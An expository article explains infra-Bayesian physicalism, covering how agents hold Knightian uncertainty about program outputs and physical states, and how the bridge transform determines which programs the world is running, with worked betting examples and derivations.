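# Logical and Computational Uncertainty in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism

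## What it means to be uncertain about a computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of rational agents that are part of the world they reason about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. An agent here is anything that receives observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. In the theory, each agent has joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs.

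In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the reason for this pairing to the host, Daniel Filan. The standard model of an agent draws a fixed line between agent and environment, which only actions and observations cross. It cannot represent the fact that somebody built the agent, or that something might alter or destroy it. It also fits badly with physics. Physical theories describe fields and particles, but the agent's hypotheses have to predict what its camera will show, so each hypothesis needs a long list of rules for translating between the two. In Kosoy's alternative, hypotheses describe the world from no particular point of view. The agent searches that description for places where its own source code is running, and it should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. To do this, it needs beliefs about what programs output, including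 programs it has never run.

### A digit nobody has looked up

A short program can print the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. A laptop would finish the job in moments, but a person without a computer does not know the digit and, if pressed to bet, would probably give all ten digits equal probability. A program for the $10^{100}$th digit is hardly any longer, yet nobody has the resources to run it to the end. Both digits are settled mathematical facts, with no chance involved. No theorem supports the equal probabilities either, since nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. The person is uncertain because she does not know what follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, which she already accepts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

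Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a computation for someone who is certain of the axioms involved. The theory's own axioms, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, are that probabilities are never negative, that the probabilities of incompatible claims can be added, and that every logical truth has probability 1. It follows that if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), and let $A$ stand for the axioms of arithmetic together with a definition of π. If the digit is a 7, a finite calculation proves $\phi$ from $A$, so $P(\phi) \ge P(A)$, and anyone certain of $A$ must give $\phi$ probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same calculation refutes $\phi$, and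 its probability must be 0. Either way, the probability cannot be 1/10, even before anybody has done the calculation.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, because the laws of probability suit only a reasoner who already knows every consequence of her beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the point to I. J. Good in 1950 and Clark Glymour in 1980. Defenders of the laws usually argue that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that together are certain to lose money. But according to *Embedded Agency*, only a reasoner who knows all the consequences of her beliefs can avoid every Dutch book, so the argument gives little help to someone who hasn't worked them out. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sound theory that is rich enough to express arithmetic.

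Logical inductors relax the laws of probability and require only that a reasoner's probabilities improve in the right way as it calculates. Kosoy and Appel instead keep probability theory largely intact and treat the outputs of programs as unknowns like any others. A belief can then cover a world in which an uncomputed digit is 7 and a world in which it is 3, even though at most one of them is mathematically possible. The agent must still decide what probabilities to give these possibilities, and in the cases that matter most, Kosoy and Appel want it not to settle on a single probability for each.

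### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An agent has Knightian uncertainty when it has no single probability to give for an event. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about uncertainty that nobody can measure. A standard example is an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. An agent that assigns red a probability of 50% treats this urn exactly like one it knows to hold fifty of each. It can represent its ignorance more faithfully by keeping every probability of red from 0 to 1. If it then learns that at most 25 of the balls are red, it keeps only the probabilities from 0 to 1/4.

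In general the agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and the set is convex: along with any two distributions it contains every weighted average of them. The requirement is natural, since someone who cannot rule out either of two distributions, and has no view on which is likelier, cannot rule out a coin toss between them. It also makes no difference to decisions. The expected loss under an average of two distributions is the average of the two expected losses, so it never exceeds the larger one, and only the largest expected loss matters to the infra-Bayesian rule for choosing. Writing $K$ for the set and $L(a,x)$ for the loss when the agent takes action $a$ and the truth is $x$, the agent picks the action that attains

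$$\min_a \max_{p \in K} \mathbb{E}_p[L(a,x)].$$

It acts as if an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel nickname Murphy, were free to select the most damaging distribution in the set.

With two outcomes, a convex set of probability distributions is an interval. Kosoy gave the example of 0.3 to 0.45 in an earlier interview with Filan. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and the agent places the probability of a 1 somewhere in that interval. The agent can bet on 0, bet on 1, or decline to bet. It loses 1 if it bets wrong, nothing if it bets right, and a fixed 0.4 if it declines.

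| Action | Loss if the output is 0 | Loss if the output is 1 | Worst-case expected loss | Expected loss at the midpoint, 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Bet on 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Decline | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent declines to bet. An agent that averaged over the interval and settled on 0.375 would bet on 0. Filan asked Kosoy what one loses by averaging like this, and she answered that any average is again a single distribution, with guarantees only for environments that the distribution fits. Using the set gives a stronger guarantee that the agent's expected loss is no greater than the figure it computed, as long as the true distribution is in the set.

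This guarantee can lead an agent to miss better payoffs, as a test case in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows. The agent plays a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing with a probability that the environment chooses anew at every step within known limits. The worst probabilities within those limits are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2, even through a long run in which arm 1 pays better. This is right given the set-up, because a payoff chosen anew each round carries no information about the next round. Someone who suspects that the probabilities are more stable should start from different beliefs, and the paper includes a second slot machine on which the agent does learn despite its Knightian uncertainty.

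### When the truth is not on the list

Kosoy and Appel adopted these sets to address a problem about learning, not to handle digits of π. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa (Kosoy), describes the problem. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if the true environment is on the list. But the real world contains the learner, and perhaps other agents more complex than the learner, so no hypothesis that the learner can compute describes the world exactly. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning and decision for that situation. Its hypotheses are convex sets, and each can correctly describe some property of the world while leaving the rest open.

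*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that wrongly assumes a coin has a fixed unknown bias and that its tosses are independent. The tosses actually come in blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After fifteen tosses the learner has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at $(5+1)/(15+2)$, or about 35%, just before sixteen heads in a row. Its forecasts keep swinging like this and never approach the truth. Kosoy's example for Filan is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits follow nothing the agent could compute. A Bayesian has to commit to a forecast of the odd bits, and a bad one can stop it from learning the rule for the even bits. The set of all distributions that obey the even-bit rule contains the truth whatever the odd bits do.

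The problem gets worse when something in the environment can outguess the agent. In a thought experiment from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, two yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have either answer, and a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The other player may bet yes, bet no, or refuse; a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to be right half the time, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average and bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask a question he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. To predict this loss with a single distribution, Bob would have to suppose that his bet influences the right answer. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every distribution in which each question is equally likely to have either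 answer, and leaves Omega's choice of question open. She refuses, because for each way of betting, this set contains a distribution under which she loses on average, while refusing loses nothing under any of them.

An agent's hypotheses cannot fully describe a computation it lacks the resources to run, just as they cannot fully describe other features of the world, so a theory of learning can also apply to logical uncertainty. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism deals with logical uncertainty to some extent, and does so better when the agent also has a computer to experiment with. In her view, physicalism adds nothing more about logical uncertainty itself, but applies this treatment to the problem of agents that are part of their own world.

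### Contributions, ultradistributions and conjunction

The physicalist framework needs an object slightly more general than a set of probability distributions. It uses losses, which the agent wants to keep small and which are never negative in what follows.

Let $X$ be a finite set of possibilities. A *contribution* on $X$ is a function $\theta$ that gives each possibility $x$ a mass $\theta(x) \ge 0$, with a total of at most 1. A probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. The expected value of a loss function $f$ is

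$$\theta(f) = \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) f(x),$$

the usual formula, so any mass missing from the total adds nothing to the sum. Missing mass counts as zero loss, the best result there is.

An *ultradistribution* $\Theta$ on $X$ is a set of contributions with four properties. It is convex, and it is closed, which means that it includes its own limit points. Whenever it contains $\theta$ it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than $\theta$. And it contains at least one full probability distribution. Its expected loss is the maximum over its members:

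$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta(f).$$

Including the smaller contributions does not change any expected loss, because removing mass never raises a loss. In the betting example, write $a$ for the mass on output 0 and $b$ for the mass on output 1. The interval from 0.3 to 0.45 becomes the set of all non-negative pairs with $a \le 0.7$, $b \le 0.45$ and $a + b \le 1$. A bet on 0 loses 1 when the output is 1, so its expected loss is the largest possible $b$, which is 0.45 as before.

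*Total uncertainty* over a set of possibilities $A \subseteq X$, written $\top_A$, represents complete ignorance within $A$. It is the ultradistribution of all contributions that put no mass outside $A$. The expected loss of a loss function $f$ under $\top_A$ is the largest value that $f$ takes in $A$. For an unread digit of π, $A$ is the set of ten digits, and a bet that loses 1 unless the digit is a 7 has an expected loss of 1. A uniform distribution over the digits would give 0.9.

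Adding a fact to a belief, or supposing that a program gives some output, means taking the *conjunction* $\Theta \cap \top_A$, which consists of the members of $\Theta$ that put no mass outside $A$. In the betting example, supposing that the output is 1 leaves the pairs with $a = 0$ and $b \le 0.45$, so the expected loss of any $f$ is $0.45\,f(1)$. Unlike ordinary conditioning, conjunction does not scale the remaining mass back up to 1. It has the same effect on expected loss as keeping $\Theta$ and setting the loss to zero outside $A$. The result need not be an ultradistribution, since it may contain no full distribution (here the greatest total mass is 0.45), but the formula for expected loss still applies.

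Rescaling is harmless with a single distribution, but with a set of distributions it can make an agent act against its own plans. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a coin example that uses rewards instead of losses. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Planning ahead, it expects truthful answers to earn 1 on average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while always saying "tails" earns 0.5 and 0.75. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25.

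Now suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent rescales each environment to this branch and forgets the other branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two answers then look equally good, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It regains that reason if it remembers that the unseen branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and leaves the mass of the observed branch at one half. Conjunction also leaves the masses unscaled, and it assigns zero loss to everything outside $A$.

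## How beliefs about programs and physics are written down

An ultradistribution can range over any finite set of possibilities. In the physicalist framework, each possibility consists of a list of outputs for all the programs under consideration and a complete state of the physical world. The agent can be uncertain about both parts and about how one depends on the other.

### Computational universes

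Kosoy and Appel start with a finite set $R$ of programs and a finite set $\Sigma$ of symbols, the output alphabet. Each program in $R$ outputs one symbol. If a program takes an input, each combination of program and input counts as a separate member of $R$. An output several symbols long takes several members, one for each symbol. A *computational universe* is a function $y$ that assigns an output $y(r)$ to every program $r$ in $R$. The set of all such functions is

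$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R,$$

and it has $|\Sigma|^{|R|}$ elements. Three programs that each print 0 or 1 give $2^3 = 8$ computational universes. A hundred such programs give $2^{100}$, which is more than $10^{30}$.

Many kinds of question can enter $\Gamma$ in this way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later restatement of the theory, lists the product of 7 and 9, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and the colour of one square in Conway's Game of Life after a million steps from a given start. (The Game of Life is a grid of cells that change colour by fixed rules.)

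If every program in $R$ eventually stops and prints something, exactly one element of $\Gamma$ lists the programs' actual outputs. The others are mathematically false. For example, some list 16 as the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9. Kosoy and Appel keep the false elements because an agent can't tell which they are until it runs the programs or proves something about them.

$\Gamma$ is a set with no logic built into it. A computational universe in $\Gamma$ may assign 0 to a program and 1 to the same program with its variables renamed. Relations between programs hold only if a hypothesis puts no mass on the computational universes that break them.

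This is also why the agent can assign a probability other than 0 or 1 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In the physicalist framework, the claim is the subset of $\Gamma$ containing the computational universes that assign a 7 to the program for that digit. The ten possible digits correspond to ten subsets that don't overlap, so their probabilities must add up to 1, but each can be 1/10. However, the laws of probability no longer connect any program to any other, so any connections the agent knows about have to come from its hypotheses.

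### Three programs and a bet

Suppose $R$ contains three programs, $p$, $q$ and $r$, each of which prints 0 or 1. The program $r$ runs the other two and prints 1 if exactly one of them printed 1. This operation is called "exclusive or", written $r = p \text{ XOR } q$. Of the eight computational universes, four violate the relation, and a hypothesis that includes it puts no mass on them. The agent now considers betting that $r$ prints 1, and it loses 1 if the bet is wrong. These are the four computational universes that remain:

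| $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Loss from betting on $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, the bet has an expected loss of 0.5. Under total uncertainty over the four, the expected loss is 1, because the ultradistribution includes a distribution that puts all its mass on the first row.

The agent could also have started with a belief about all eight computational universes and added the XOR relation later by conjunction. This works under total uncertainty. If $F$ is the set of four universes that satisfy the relation, then $\top_\Gamma \cap \top_F = \top_F$, and the expected loss is still 1. But if the agent started with a probability of 1/8 for each universe, the two losing rows keep 1/8 each after conjunction, and the expected loss falls to 0.25, which makes the bet look better than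 it is. An agent that assigns ordinary probabilities to program outputs and knows about the relation should therefore include the relation in its hypothesis from the start.

Once a hypothesis includes the relation, it doesn't need to list $r$, since the agent can work out $r$ from $p$ and $q$. Kosoy and Appel proved that leaving out dependent programs like $r$ doesn't change which facts about programs the physical world contains according to the hypothesis.

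### Unknown correlations

Now suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to $p$ printing 1 and has Knightian uncertainty about $q$. This description is incomplete because it does not specify whether the output of $q$ may depend on the output of $p$.

Suppose first that it may. The adversary can then choose $q$ separately for each value of $p$. By making $q$ equal to $p$ every time, it ensures that $r$ always prints 0. Writing $\mu$ for the distribution of $p$ and $L(p,q)$ for the loss, the expected loss is

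$$\sum_{p} \mu(p) \max_{q} L(p,q) = 0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 1.$$

If $q$ may not depend on $p$, the adversary has to settle on one distribution for $q$ that applies whatever $p$ prints. The maximum then moves outside the sum:

$$\max_{q} \sum_{p} \mu(p) L(p,q) = \max(0.1,\ 0.9) = 0.9.$$

The 0.1 comes from $q = 0$, where the agent loses only if $p$ also prints 0. The 0.9 comes from $q = 1$. Mixtures of the two give values in between, so the adversary gains nothing by randomizing.

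The difference matters because two programs may be related in a way the agent hasn't noticed. If they compute the same digit of π by different formulas, for example, an agent that doesn't know this has no grounds for treating their outputs as independent. Kosoy and Appel's standard way of extending a belief about one thing to a belief about a second is the *semidirect product*, which lets the second depend on the first in any way that the agent's uncertainty about the second permits. Combining the distribution of $p$ with total uncertainty about $q$ in this way gives an expected loss of 1. A hypothesis gives the lower expected loss, 0.9, only if it explicitly rules out dependence.

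An agent can also have Knightian uncertainty about only the correlation between two programs. Suppose it knows that $p$ and $q$ each print 1 with probability 1/2. If the two are independent, $r$ also prints 1 with probability 1/2, and the bet has an expected loss of 0.5. But the known probabilities also allow $p$ and $q$ to always agree, in which case $r$ never prints 1, or to always disagree, in which case $r$ always prints 1. An agent that leaves the correlation open therefore has an expected loss of 1, even though it has exact probabilities for both $p$ and $q$.

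*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses an operation called the *free product* for this kind of belief. The free product takes a belief about each of several quantities and returns the set of all joint contributions that agree with every one of those beliefs, with no restriction on how the quantities correlate.

Independence can be hard to express with convex sets. Suppose the agent is totally uncertain about both $p$ and $q$ but believes that they are independent. Its set has to include the distribution in which both programs certainly print 0 and the one in which both certainly print 1, since outputs that are certain are trivially independent. Because the set is convex, it also contains the average of these two distributions, in which both programs print 0 with probability 1/2 and both print 1 with probability 1/2, so their outputs are perfectly correlated. This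 problem doesn't arise in the example where $p$ prints 1 with probability 0.9, because every distribution in the set agrees about $p$, and averaging them changes only the probability for $q$.

### Physical states

The second part of a possibility is an element of a set $\Phi$ of physical states. Kosoy described $\Phi$ to Filan as a timeless state space. Each element covers everything that happens across space and time, so it can be thought of as a complete history. In the restatement, $\Phi$ might be the set of all histories of a grid of two-state cells over a given number of steps, or the set of all possible records of a repeated game between two players. $\Phi$ only needs to be a finite set.

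Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$. One hypothesis can describe the world as particles and another as fields, and the agent can consider both without a dictionary between them. A loss function defined on particles would be meaningless under a hypothesis that contains only fields, so Kosoy and Appel define losses on facts about programs instead of on $\Phi$. These facts have the same form under every hypothesis. A later step, the bridge transform, determines which of them the physical world contains under each hypothesis.

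A *physicalist hypothesis* is an ultradistribution $\Theta$ on $\Gamma \times \Phi$, the set of all pairs $(y, x)$ of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$.

A common way to build a hypothesis is to leave the outputs of the programs completely open and give a probability distribution $\phi_y$ over physical states for each computational universe $y$. This is a semidirect product, written $\top_\Gamma \ltimes \phi$, and for a loss function $f$ on pairs its expected loss is

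$$\Theta(f) = \max_{y \in \Gamma} \sum_{x \in \Phi} \phi_y(x)\, f(y,x).$$

The adversary chooses the outputs of the programs, and then the physical world follows ordinary probabilities that may depend on that choice.

In the quantum-mechanics article's richer example, the only programs are the agent's own source code run on each possible sequence of observations, and their outputs are actions. A computational universe is therefore a complete plan, with an action for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations, two possible actions and two steps, there are $2 + 4 = 6$ sequences and $2^6 = 64$ plans. A physical state lists an outcome for every measurement that could be made on the agent and its surroundings. The agent is totally uncertain about which plan its code will produce. For each plan, quantum theory gives a separate probability distribution over the outcomes of each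 measurement, and the free product combines these distributions without assuming anything about correlations.

### A result on a screen

In the physicalist framework, *entanglement* means any dependence between the outputs of programs and the physical state, and is unrelated to quantum entanglement. Many hypotheses have some entanglement because of what they describe. For example, if $\Phi$ is a set of histories for a grid of cells, different histories correspond to different outputs of the program that calculates how the grid evolves. If $\Phi$ is a set of histories of a game, the histories in which a player cooperates correspond to computational universes in which that player's code outputs "cooperate".

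Kosoy's example for Filan is a computer that runs a program whose result nobody knows yet. The agent is uncertain about the program's output and about the number that will appear on the screen, but it knows that the two will match. The simplest version has one program $p$, which prints 0 or 1, and two physical states, one in which the screen shows 0 and one in which it shows 1. Suppose the agent can look at the screen and then bet on the output of $p$, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong. Three hypotheses give very different results, all of them starting from total uncertainty about $p$:

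| Hypothesis | Expected loss if the agent bets on the digit shown | Expected loss if it always bets on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The screen matches the output of $p$ with probability 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| The screen shows 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever $p$ outputs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total uncertainty over all four pairs | 1 | 1 |

With the entangled hypothesis, the screen gives the agent nearly all the information it needs, even though the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the possible outputs of $p$. When the screen is unrelated to $p$, betting on the digit shown has an expected loss of 0.5 only because the screen works as a coin toss. Betting against the digit would do equally well. Under total uncertainty, the screen may be wrong every time, so looking at it doesn't help.

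Kosoy told Filan that the approach fails without entanglement, because entanglement determines which programs are running in the physical world. If the physical state doesn't depend on a program's output, the hypothesis gives no reason to think the program is running.

In Kosoy's account, the agent starts with many hypotheses, each with a different kind of entanglement or with none, so nobody has to specify the right entanglement by hand. The agent chooses in advance a policy that covers every sequence of observations it might receive, and it doesn't revise its beliefs as observations arrive. But the policy's actions for a given sequence depend mostly on the hypotheses that fit that sequence, so the agent behaves much as if it had learned from its observations which hypotheses to keep.

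### Probabilities across hypotheses, Knightian uncertainty within them

The agent's beliefs have two layers. Across hypotheses it has an ordinary probability distribution, the prior, which gives hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a weight $\zeta(i)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Kosoy wants the prior to favour simple hypotheses. Inside each hypothesis, the agent has Knightian uncertainty, and, as the restatement puts it, no contribution in the set is more likely than any other. For a loss $f$ that depends only on the outputs of programs, the overall expected loss is

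$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\, \Theta_i(f).$$

The adversary picks the worst contribution within each hypothesis, but it can't choose which hypothesis is true.

In the XOR example, suppose the agent gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that the four computational universes are equally likely, and 0.2 to the hypothesis of total uncertainty over them. Betting on $r = 1$ has an expected loss of $0.8 \cdot 0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.6$. If the adversary could also choose the hypothesis, the expected loss would be 1.

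If an agent also had Knightian uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, its hypotheses would be almost useless. One of them is total uncertainty about everything, and its expected loss for any $f$ is the maximum of $f$, which no other hypothesis can exceed. An adversary choosing among the hypotheses could always choose this one, so it alone would determine the expected loss of every action. With ordinary weights, a hypothesis that makes definite predictions affects the agent's choices in proportion to its weight.

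The agent also can't collapse the two layers by averaging its hypotheses into one, because each has its own $\Phi$. Even when two hypotheses use the same physical states, averaging them can destroy information. Suppose a screen always shows the output of $p$ under one hypothesis and always shows the opposite under another, with total uncertainty about $p$ in both. Under either hypothesis, the physical state depends entirely on what $p$ outputs. But an even mixture of the two sets contains one distribution in which $p$ outputs 0 and another in which $p$ outputs 1, and in both of them the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the screen in those two distributions no longer depends on $p$.

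To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and only then average the results using the prior weights. They prove that this is equivalent to labeling each physical state with the hypothesis it belongs to, so that no two hypotheses share a state.

### Programs that never halt

$\Gamma$ assigns an output to every program, including those that run forever and never output anything. No general method can identify all such programs. Filan asked Kosoy whether the agent also needs to be uncertain about which programs halt. She said that she and Appel had worried about this at first and then realized that they could ignore it. If a program never halts, the agent remains uncertain about an output that doesn't exist, and nothing it observes can conflict with any of the possibilities. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests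 reading each entry in a computational universe as the statement that if the program halts, it has the given output. For a program that never halts, every such statement is true.

When $R$ contains programs that never halt, several computational universes fit the mathematical facts equally well, since they differ only in the outputs they assign to those programs. This causes no problem for evidence, but it does for decisions if the agent's losses depend on those outputs. For example, a bet on the output of a program that never halts will never pay out either way, but an agent that is totally uncertain about the program, and whose loss function includes the bet, will still judge the bet by its worst case.

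The convention also limits what $\Gamma$ can express. Filan suggested that a program that checks the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might output "true" in one computational universe and "false" in another. Kosoy said that this was about right, except that no single program can settle the question by running, and one can check only finite approximations. A program that searches the first million cases and outputs whether it found a counterexample has a definite output, so it fits into $\Gamma$ easily. A program that searches forever and prints 1 when it finds a counterexample gets an output in every computational universe, whether it halts or not. No element of $\Gamma$ records whether the search ends, which is what a mathematician would want to know.

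### What finite sets leave out

Kosoy and Appel require $R$, $\Sigma$ and $\Phi$ to be finite and have the agent act for a fixed number of steps. They call these restrictions simplifications. Their finite $R$ can't contain all programs, although Kosoy, describing $\Gamma$ informally to Filan, assigned an output to every program for a universal computer. A finite $\Phi$ can't contain every value of a continuous quantity such as position. An agent with a fixed number of steps doesn't fit directly into the usual theory of learning, which concerns how well an agent does as its time grows without limit.

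The restatement offers a simple justification for using a set $R$ that leaves out most programs. One can think of a finite $\Gamma$ as a coarser version of an infinite one, in which the agent groups together all computational universes that agree about the programs in $R$. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the outputs of the omitted programs completely open, so a hypothesis about a few programs is also a legitimate hypothesis about all of them.

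According to the restatement, the rest of the theory should carry over smoothly to an infinite $\Gamma$. Kosoy's work on the infinite case suggests that the definitions need more care. She wrote in 2023 that defining the bridge transform using only a notion of which computational universes are close to one another runs into problems, and she proposed a new kind of mathematical space for the purpose. Continuity is another difficulty. In the finite case, a small change to a hypothesis makes only a small change to the result of the bridge transform. With a continuous $\Phi$, the two possible outputs of a program could lead to distinct physical states that converge along a sequence of hypotheses. The physical state determines the output under every hypothesis in the sequence, but gives no information about it in the limit, where the two states coincide. The limiting hypothesis therefore no longer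 implies that the program is running.

The quantum-mechanics article handles one infinite case with existing tools. Infinitely many measurements could be made on a quantum system, so the article builds a hypothesis for every finite collection of measurements, applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, and keeps only the contributions that all the results share. This works because a larger collection can only narrow the agent's beliefs about its programs. The set of programs is still finite, since the agent has finitely many possible observations and a fixed number of steps.

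## Why the framework needs Knightian uncertainty about program outputs

Entanglement lets the agent work out which programs are running. In the test that Kosoy described informally to Filan, the agent compares what a hypothesis predicts about the physical world if a program prints 0 with what it predicts if the program prints 1. If no physical state is possible under both predictions, the universe is certainly running the program. If the predictions are identical, the agent has no reason to think the program is running. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that it is running.

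In this framework, a program can run without a computer executing it. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the multiplication of 7 by 9 is running if anything in the physical world depends on its result. It is running if anyone has typed it into a working calculator or worked it out in their head, or if 63 objects have ever stood in seven rows of nine.

The agent can apply the test only if its hypothesis lets it suppose each possible output. Because of how the bridge transform is defined, an exact probability makes the test useless, even if it is strictly between 0 and 1 and so rules out no output.

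### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ about pairs $(y, x)$ and adds a third item, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes. The set $\alpha$ contains the universes that the physical world leaves open, so it records which facts about programs the physical world contains. If every universe in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the program is running. If the universes in $\alpha$ give it different outputs, the program is not running or is running only in part. For example, they might all give an even digit as its output, but not all the same digit.

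The bridge transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is the set of all contributions $\theta$ on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ that meet two conditions:

1. $\theta$ puts mass on a triple only if $y$ is in $\alpha$, because the physical world can't rule out the actual outputs.
2. For every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, the contribution $\theta_s$ is a member of $\Theta$, where

$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{y:\, s(y) = y'} \;\sum_{\alpha \ni y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x).$$

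The function $s$ is a rule for changing the outputs of programs. To calculate $\theta_s$, we move the mass on each triple $(y, \alpha, x)$ to $(s(y), x)$ if $s(y)$ is in $\alpha$, and discard it otherwise. In Kosoy and Appel's reading, the agent may change the computational universe freely as long as it preserves the facts that the physical world contains, and the hypothesis must still allow the result. They add that this reading came after the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties.

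In the earlier screen example with total uncertainty about $p$, suppose that the screen now always matches the output. Since $p$ is the only program, a computational universe is just its output. Consider a contribution with all its mass on the triple in which $p$ prints 0, the screen shows 0, and $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$, which means that $p$ is not running. If $s$ changes 0 to 1, the mass moves to the pair in which $p$ prints 1 and the screen shows 0, because 1 is in $\alpha$. The hypothesis rules out that pair, so the contribution is not in the bridge transform. If $\alpha = \{0\}$ instead, the new output is outside $\alpha$, so the mass is removed and there is no conflict. Under this hypothesis, $p$ is therefore running.

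### Why a program might always be running

One kind of contribution satisfies both conditions for every hypothesis. The proof in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* takes any member of $\Theta$ and attaches the set $\{y\}$ to each computational universe $y$. Any tampering then either leaves $y$ alone or discards its mass, so the result is the original member or a smaller one, and $\Theta$ contains both. When $\alpha = \{y\}$, the physical world determines every output, and all programs are running.

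Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that shrinking the sets $\alpha$ in any member of the bridge transform, without removing $y$, gives another member. So a hypothesis can imply that a program is certainly running, but never that it certainly isn't. Kosoy explained this to Filan by pointing out that one can always describe the world in finer detail. A description in terms of tennis balls may be a coarse version of one in terms of atoms, and the atoms may be running programs that don't appear in the coarser description. The agent can't rule out a level finer than the finest one it knows.

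A physicalist agent's preference that a program not run therefore has no effect on its decisions, because the worst case is always that the program runs. So Kosoy and Appel restrict the agent to losses that never increase when more programs run, which they call the *monotonicity principle*. For such losses, the worst case is that as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, so the important quantity is the largest probability that $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ allows for a program not running.

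### Exact probabilities make every program run

Now let the hypothesis be a single probability distribution $\mu$ over pairs, together with its smaller contributions. Take any member $\theta$ of the bridge transform whose total mass is 1. We can see what $\theta$ must look like from two choices of $s$.

If $s$ is the identity, $\theta_s$ is $\theta$ with $\alpha$ summed out, and it can't exceed $\mu$ anywhere. Both have total mass 1, so they are equal. Therefore, for every universe $y_0$ and state $x$, $\theta$ puts mass exactly $\mu(y_0, x)$ on the triples with true universe $y_0$ and state $x$.

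If $s$ instead sends every universe to $y_0$, it collects all the mass on triples whose $\alpha$ contains $y_0$. That total can't exceed $\mu(y_0, x)$ either:

$$\sum_{y} \sum_{\alpha \ni y_0} \theta(y, \alpha, x) \;\le\; \mu(y_0, x) \;=\; \sum_{\alpha} \theta(y_0, \alpha, x).$$

The sum on the left includes everything on the right, because $y_0$ is in $\alpha$ whenever $y_0$ is the true universe. The triples with true universe $y_0$ therefore already reach the bound, which leaves no mass for triples in which $y_0$ is in $\alpha$ but another universe is true. The same holds for every $y_0$, so $\alpha$ contains only the true universe, and every program is running.

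The physical state served only as a label in this argument. If the agent gives $p$ a probability of exactly 1/2, the bridge transform no longer distinguishes a screen that displays the result of $p$ from a screen connected to nothing.

Kosoy told a reader that the theory needs infra-Bayesianism rather than ordinary probability theory, because with Bayesian hypotheses all programs are, more or less, always running. Asking whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's result. As a rough illustration, she said the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes. She added that exact probabilities also undermine the agent's reasoning about its own actions, which are program outputs too.

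This problem arises even if the agent has an exact probability for the output of only one program, $q$, and is totally uncertain about all others. If a full-mass member of the bridge transform left $q$'s output open in some universe, we could choose an $s$ that changes $q$'s output from 0 to 1 in one such universe and changes nothing in the other universes. The probability that $q$ prints 1 would then exceed its exact value, which is inconsistent with the hypothesis. So $q$ is running.

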